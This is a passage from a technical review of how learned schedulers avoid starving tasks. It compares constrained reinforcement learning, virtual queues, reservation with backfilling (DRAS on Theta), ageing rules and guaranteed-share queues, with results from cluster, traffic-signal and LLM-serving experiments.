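The first test has 50 parking spaces and between 5 and 30 chargers. Flexible jobs make up 70% of arrivals and need 2 to 6 units of charging, with 3 to 12 time slots to spare. The other 30% are tight jobs, which need 6 to 13 units and have 1 to 5 slots to spare. The target is for at least half of the tight jobs to finish on time.

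The paper compares the outcome-fair policy with the plain Whittle index and with an "input-fair" policy that reserves 30% of the chargers for tight jobs. The outcome-fair policy consistently completed a larger share of tight jobs than the input-fair policy, but the paper shows the completion rates only in graphs.

The 30% quota is a weak baseline. Tight jobs are 30% of arrivals, but on average they need more than twice as much charging as other jobs, so they make up about half of the work. A quota based on their share of the work would have been a fairer comparison.

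The debt also grew very slowly in this test, because the paper multiplied each change by 0.00005. Even a tiny debt matters between two jobs with time to spare, since their indices are otherwise equal. But if one tight job arrived per slot and none ever finished, the debt would take more than 50,000 slots, compared with the test's 5,000, to grow large enough for a tight job with time to spare to outrank a flexible job with no time to spare.

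The second test had 80 spaces and made flexible jobs more profitable. The outcome-fair policy completed more tight jobs than the plain index but earned less. The lost profit was largest with 20 to 25 chargers and almost disappeared with 50, which was enough capacity for both groups.

### Violations in recent experiments

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, tested limits directly relevant to starvation. One caps how long a light can stay green, and the others cap how many times in a row the controller can skip a light or a phase. The cost is the share of lights or phases that violate the limit. A separate network learns to predict this cost, which gives the multiplier a steadier signal early in training.

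They simulated networks of 12 to 48 junctions with traffic data from Hangzhou, Jinan and New York. Compared with the same base algorithm using a fixed penalty, the learned multiplier cut average delay by 14% and let 33% more vehicles finish their journeys. Compared with IPPO, which trains each junction separately with a fixed penalty, the gains were only 3% and 4%. The constrained method had the fewest violations in almost every test.

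A limit only rules out policies, so it can't raise the best achievable throughput. A 33% gain over the version with a fixed penalty therefore suggests that version trained poorly or had a badly chosen penalty. When Satheesh and Powell applied all three limits together, IPPO had slightly lower delay and higher throughput, but more violations.

The constraint also applies to an average over the whole network, so it can miss a starved approach. In the New York simulation, with 48 junctions of 12 lights each, a light that never turns green adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the share of lights in violation. It adds the same amount at every step, however long drivers have waited.

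*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) includes a task in which an agent plans production and maintenance while meeting demand. Constrained policy optimisation and one Lagrangian method quickly reduced all types of violation to low levels, but another Lagrangian method, DDPG-Lag, kept leaving demand unmet and breaking the limits on maintenance time. The choice of training algorithm can therefore matter as much as the use of a multiplier.

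In a small job-scheduling test, *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) required an agent to reduce its backlog by at least four jobs per episode. In a single run, the agent's total violation of this constraint was far smaller than an unconstrained agent's, but it earned less reward.

The final policy may also be worse than an earlier one. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to control simulated machines while communicating as rarely as possible. On a pendulum, the best saved version of the Lagrangian agent had a violation rate of 7.95%, but the final version averaged 43%. On a drone, the rate rose from 35% to 59%. An operator who checks only the average cost during training could miss that the policy has got worse.

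### Limits that no policy can meet

If the agent cannot meet a limit, the multiplier never stops rising. Suppose the limit on the longest wait in the three-policy example were 5 minutes. The agent would soon settle on C, which is 5 minutes over the limit, and each round would add another 0.02 to the multiplier. After about 2,700 rounds, the agent would prefer a policy with an average delay of 60 minutes and a longest wait of 9, adding 54 minutes to the average delay to shorten the longest wait by one minute.

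Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained agents to heat a simulated house. The limit allowed no time outside a comfortable temperature range, but some episodes began outside it and the house had no cooling. The multiplier rose to its cap of 100 in all ten training runs.

The constrained agents used about 30% more energy than agents trained with a fixed weight of 2. They still broke the limit, but by 11% to 43% less than the fixed-weight agents did. Their behaviour depended on the cap the designers had chosen, so designers still have to choose a weight when the limit is impossible to meet.

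Virtual queues have the same weakness. If a group can't reach its target completion rate, its debt keeps growing until its jobs outrank all others. A designer can test a limit beforehand by training an agent to minimise only the quantity it restricts. If even that agent exceeds the limit, the limit is probably too strict.

### When the load changes

A limit on an expected cost applies to the mix of conditions used in training. Suppose a scheduler's longest wait is 20 minutes on quiet days and 60 on busy ones. If half of the training days are busy, the average is 40 minutes, which meets a limit of 40. If 80% of days are later busy, the average rises to 52 and breaks the limit, even though the scheduler behaves as before.

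Updating a multiplier or virtual queue during live operation can help, but only while there is enough capacity. Kim and Vojnović's guarantee for their learned scheduler requires a load below 1, and its upper bound on queue length includes a term inversely proportional to the spare capacity. With ten servers, raising the load from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the spare capacity from 2 servers to 0.5, which makes that term four times as large. In a lasting overload, no update rule can keep every task's wait within a fixed limit unless the scheduler turns some tasks away.

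### Who sets the limit

The choice of limits or targets determines who waits. Satheesh and Powell based their traffic limits on a German guideline for traffic signals. In the outcome-fair policy, the system's designer chooses each group's target completion rate.

Whoever sets a limit also needs to know how much tightening it would increase average delay. Once the multiplier has settled, it gives approximately this increase per unit of tightening, for small changes. In the three-policy example the multiplier is 0.1, so reducing the limit on the expected longest wait from 40 minutes to 39 raises average delay from 3 minutes to 3.1.

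Meeting a stricter limit can require giving up much more of the main objective. In the heating experiment by Liebeskind and colleagues, avoiding a given amount of discomfort took about a hundred times as much energy near full compliance as at lower weights.

An operator may want to change the limit after seeing how much delay it adds. With Sootla and colleagues' method, the operator only has to change the starting budget. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, although some runs went over budget. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept more runs within budget.

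## When is it better to build the guarantee into the scheduler itself?

Constrained training seldom rules out violations of a limit completely. Operators who can state a limit exactly and can't accept even one violation can instead restrict what the scheduler can do, so that the restriction holds whatever the agent has learned. A built-in rule can also supply an action the agent lacks, which no change to the reward can do.

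### Reservation and backfilling

Suppose a cluster has four machines, whose current jobs will end at minutes 10, 20, 30 and 40. The next job in the queue needs all four machines at once. Many small jobs, each needing one machine, are waiting behind it. If the scheduler starts any job that fits, a small job takes each machine as it becomes free. The four machines are then almost never free together, and the large job waits for as long as small jobs keep coming.

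A *reservation* gives the large job a start time. All four machines can be free at minute 40, so the scheduler reserves them from then. By itself, this leaves one machine idle for 30 minutes, another for 20 and a third for 10, or 60 machine-minutes in total. Backfilling puts small jobs into these gaps if they will finish by minute 40. If jobs of 25, 20 and 15 minutes are waiting, the first two fit, and idle time falls to 15 machine-minutes. If the 15-minute job started at minute 10 instead, the 20-minute job would still fit but the 25-minute job would not, leaving 25 machine-minutes idle. Idle time therefore depends on which jobs are chosen for backfilling, and an agent can learn to make that choice.

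The scheduler has to know when running jobs will end. On supercomputers, users state a maximum running time for each job, and the scheduler kills any job that exceeds it, so an overrunning job can't delay a reservation. The most common version, EASY backfilling, reserves machines only for the job at the front of the queue, which every job eventually reaches under first come, first served.

An agent that can choose to start nothing could imitate a reservation by turning down small jobs at minutes 10, 20 and 30. But accepting just one could undo this, since a 30-minute job started at minute 20 would delay the large job to minute 50.

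### DRAS on the Theta supercomputer

*Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* (Fan, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes DRAS, a scheduler whose agent can reserve machines for jobs. The agent first picks a job from a window of 50 at the front of the queue. If enough machines are free, the job starts and the agent picks again. Otherwise, the scheduler reserves machines for that job at the earliest possible time. The agent then fills the gaps, choosing only from jobs that will finish before the reservation begins.

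The evaluation of DRAS used a two-year log from Theta, where the smallest permitted job took up 128 of the 4,360 machines. The first two months of the log provided training data, the third served to check the trained agent, and the remaining 21 were the test. One version of DRAS was trained with policy gradients, as Decima is, and the other with Q-learning, which predicts the total reward each choice will bring.

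| Scheduler | Can reserve machines | Longest wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with backfilling | Yes | 13 |
| DRAS, policy gradient | Yes | 16 |
| DRAS, Q-learning | Yes | 20 |
| Optimiser with DRAS's objective | No | About twice DRAS's |
| Largest job that fits | No | 95 |
| Modified Decima | No | 170 |
| Random job that fits | No | 170 |

In the journal version, *DRAS* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2022), four variants of the agent had longest waits of 14 to 20 days. Almost all large jobs started through reservations, while most small ones ran as backfill. With the policy-gradient variant, reserved jobs were 8% of all jobs but used 55% of the machine time.

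First come, first served, the simplest rule, had the lowest maximum wait and needed no training. DRAS had a much lower average wait. It started small jobs far sooner, while jobs with reservations waited slightly longer than under first come, first served.

### Was it the reservation or the reward?

The 170-day result comes from a modified version of Decima, so it doesn't show that the original would starve large jobs on Theta. Fan and colleagues removed the part of Decima's network that reads a job's stages and gave it DRAS's description of the cluster instead. Decima was built for jobs that can run on however many slots are free, whereas a supercomputer job needs a fixed number of machines at once. *DRAS* describes these more flexible jobs as unaffected by starvation, although Decima did starve some of them under certain training set-ups.

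The result also says little about training on delay alone. The reward for Theta was

r = (1/3)(t̄/t_max + n̄/N + N_used/N)

where t̄ is the average time that the selected jobs have waited, t_max is the longest wait in the queue, n̄ is the average number of machines the selected jobs need, N is the number of machines in the cluster and N_used is the number in use. Neither paper gives a separate reward for the modified Decima, so it probably had the same one. In that case, it left jobs waiting for 170 days under a reward that favours large jobs and jobs that have waited a long time.

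This is partly because an agent that can't reserve machines can earn the first two reward terms only from jobs that fit at that moment. A job that needs 4,000 machines rarely fits, so the agent can rarely earn the reward for selecting it. DRAS can select the job at any time, and doing so creates a reservation.

Reservation doesn't explain the whole difference, though. At each decision, the optimiser picked the set of jobs that scored best on the same objective. It couldn't reserve machines either, yet its longest wait was far below 170 days. The modified Decima did no better on this measure than random choice, which suggests that it also learned poorly. The twofold gap between the optimiser and DRAS doesn't measure the effect of reservation alone either, because the optimiser also lacked backfilling and didn't plan ahead.

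On its second test system, the Cori supercomputer, the reward was meant to minimise average waiting time. That test is more relevant to what reservation adds to a delay reward, but the papers report Cori's longest waits only on a normalised chart.

A reservation guarantees a start time only to the job that receives it. DRAS's agent chooses that job, and nothing forces it to choose a particular one. It could leave up to 49 jobs waiting in its 50-job window and keep serving newer jobs through the remaining place.

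Reservation can't remove the conflict between shortening the average wait and shortening the longest one. In September 2019, Theta's users submitted six jobs that each needed the whole machine for 24 hours, compared with about two in a normal month. Running them early would hold up everyone else for six days in total, but postponing them would make their own waits very long. The optimiser postponed them. One version of DRAS kept the average wait below that of first come, first served, with only a slightly longer maximum wait.

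### Hard waiting limits

A simpler rule moves a task to the front of the queue once it has waited for a set time. *Hugo* (Thamsen, Verbitskiy and colleagues, 2020) adds this rule to a scheduler that learns which types of data-processing job run well side by side. Without it, a job that runs badly alongside the others might never be chosen.

After choosing a type of job, Hugo picks among the waiting jobs of that type with probabilities proportional to their waiting times. For example, jobs that have waited 30, 10 and 10 minutes have chances of 60%, 20% and 20%. A job could still wait forever if its type is never chosen, so Hugo schedules any job that reaches the limit next, regardless of how well it combines with the others.

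Thamsen and colleagues report the effect of the waiting rules on total running time, not average delay. Without the rules, Hugo finished a set of jobs 12.4% faster than a simple round-robin scheduler. With them, the gain was 10.7% when one job arrived per scheduling round and 5.4% when an average of 1.6 arrived. The drop to 10.7% may be partly because the version without waiting rules could choose from the whole set of jobs at the start. The drop to 5.4% came when jobs arrived faster than the scheduler could place them. Fewer jobs exceeded the limit than before, but some still did.

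Waits can exceed the limit because it changes only the order of service. An overdue task still has to wait for the task in service and for other overdue tasks. *Clairvoyant* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a similar rule as a hard bound on delay. The rule protects long requests in a queue for a language model that serves one request at a time, starting with those predicted to have short answers. But in a replay of 30 requests at a load of 0.8, 18.2% of long requests waited longer than the limit.

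The limit can also remove much of the benefit of short-first scheduling. In Sundaresan's simulation at a load of 0.74, with moderately varied request lengths, short-first scheduling cut the median completion time of short requests by 49% without a limit and by 18% with the default limit, compared with first come, first served. Tighter limits gave larger reductions, which is hard to explain because a very tight limit should make the queue behave like first come, first served.

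Other language-model servers add a similar rule to a learned ranking of requests. *Ranking Before Serving* raises a request's priority after two minutes by default. *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counts how many consecutive processing steps have passed over each request. When the count reaches a threshold, the request gets priority for a fixed number of steps and then returns to its normal place. *Chimera* (2026) uses the same mechanism.

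Fu and colleagues provide one of the clearer estimates of how much latency such a rule adds. The rule increased latency by less than 10% in most tests and by less than 30% in all of them. They also measured, for each request, the longest time the user went without receiving new text, including the wait for the first fragment. The rule reduced the average of this measure by a factor of up to 3.4.

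### Priority that grows with age

Instead of changing suddenly at a limit, a task's priority can rise throughout its wait. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving*, apply this to the stage in which a language model reads its prompts. With b as a positive weight, the priority is

P = α(t − a) − br

where t is the current time, a is the request's arrival time, r is the number of prompt tokens still to read, and α sets how fast priority grows.

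Since αt is the same for every request, the order depends only on αa + br, with the lowest value first, so a later request can overtake an earlier one only if it arrives soon enough afterwards. For example, if one token counts as much as 10 milliseconds of waiting, a 100-token prompt can overtake a 10,000-token prompt that has not yet started only if it arrives within 99 seconds. Boost, the tail-optimal policy described earlier, limits overtaking similarly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ordering by αa + br lowered average latency by more than 10% compared with first come, first served.

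Ageing can delay short requests too much if it gives every overdue long request priority over them, because most long requests may become overdue in a busy period. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quota instead. After every five short requests it admits, the scheduler must give one place to an overdue long request, and this requirement remains until such a request is admitted.

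They replayed 100 stretches of real traffic from Microsoft Azure in a simulator, with correct short and long labels.

| Rule | Average wait (s) | Short requests, 99th percentile (s) | Long requests, 99th percentile (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.179 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| Short first | 0.123 | 0.285 | 2.097 |
| Short first, unlimited ageing | 0.178 | 0.970 | 0.491 |
| Short first, ageing with quota | 0.146 | 0.565 | 1.446 |

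Unlimited ageing lost almost all of the improvement in the average, and short requests had worse tail delays than long ones. In a separate test with artificial traffic, its average wait was higher than under first come, first served once the system was congested. The quota kept 59% of the improvement in the average, but the slowest long requests still waited almost twice as long as under first come, first served.

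The quota has to match the traffic. In the artificial workload, 15 of every 100 requests were long. With a quota of one long request for every five short ones, the 85 short requests leave up to 17 places for long ones, which is just enough. With one for every six, there are only about 14 places, and the remaining long requests must wait until no short ones are queuing.

### Queues with guaranteed shares

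Another rule sorts jobs into several queues and guarantees each queue a share of the machines. The scheduler in *A Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (Jajoo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule. It first runs 1% to 5% of a job's tasks and uses their average duration to estimate the job's total length. It then puts the job in one of ten queues, with shorter jobs in higher-priority queues. Each queue serves jobs in order of arrival.

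Sampling reduced average completion time by a factor of 1.28 to 1.56 on three workloads, compared with estimates based on past jobs. Both methods used the same queues, so these figures don't measure how much delay the guaranteed shares added.

A guaranteed share may be too small to help. In these experiments, each queue had a tenth of the weight of the one above. Under the paper's settings, the fourth queue holds jobs with roughly 28 to 280 machine-hours of work. If only the top four queues have work, the fourth gets 0.09% of the cluster, or 0.135 of a machine out of 150. A 100-machine-hour job would then take about 31 days.

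### Blocking forbidden actions

A designer can also remove an action from the agent's choices. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a rule forbids the first, the program sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Fan and colleagues do this when the queue has fewer than 50 jobs and part of DRAS's window is empty. The restricted list for backfilling similarly prevents the agent from picking a job that would delay the reservation.

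A trained policy may depend heavily on such a block, as Jeong and colleagues' mobile-network agents did to stay within their budgets. In traffic control, a block could prevent the controller from skipping a side road more than three times in a row, however long the queue on the main road. But if two side roads reach that limit together and can't share a green light, one must wait longer. The designer has to decide in advance which limit can be exceeded.

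### Waste, gaming and unforeseen harms

Fixed rules can waste capacity. Because the scheduler kills jobs that overrun, users have a reason to overstate their running times. In the four-machine example, a job that needs 10 minutes but declares 30 can't use the 10-minute gap, so the machine stays idle.

Users can also exploit a rule once they know it. Jajoo and colleagues' scheduler sends any job with fewer than three tasks to the top queue, because sampling would delay such jobs too much. A user could split a large job into many two-task jobs to get the same priority. The paper doesn't test this, but it shows what happens when too many jobs qualify. On one workload, the scheduler improved average completion time 1.28-fold over the older method with a threshold of three tasks, but did worse than that method with a threshold of six. Killing jobs that overrun has drawbacks, but it at least discourages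 users from understating their running times to get into gaps.

A rule also protects only the tasks its designer had in mind. Zhang and colleagues designed their quota for long requests, but the scheduler identifies these by their predicted length. When they mislabelled 10% of short requests as long in the artificial workload, the average wait under the quota fell from 1.42 to 1.13 seconds, but the 99th percentile rose from 3.44 to 7.59 seconds for short requests and from 7.64 to 9.45 seconds for long ones. A limit based on waiting time alone doesn't depend on such predictions, but it doesn't account for harms such as high energy use or one user's repeated delays.

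### What a rule can guarantee under overload

In a lasting overload, no order of service can keep every wait below a fixed limit unless the operator adds capacity or turns work away. Once nearly every waiting task is overdue, moving overdue tasks to the front also no longer separates urgent tasks from the rest. The queue then follows whatever rule orders the overdue tasks, such as longest-waiting first or Hugo's weighted lottery.

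Guaranteed shares can still protect some tasks when the machine is overloaded. Suppose one group is guaranteed half of the machine and brings enough work to fill 40% of it, while everyone else brings enough to fill 80%. The first group needs only 80% of its share, so its queue stays stable. The other tasks need 80% of the machine but get the remaining 60%, so their backlog keeps growing.

Rules about order also still hold. If every request's priority grows at the same rate, a request that arrives too late to overtake an earlier one still can't overtake it, although both may wait much longer than usual. A job with a reservation still starts on time, but the jobs behind it wait longer and longer for a reservation.
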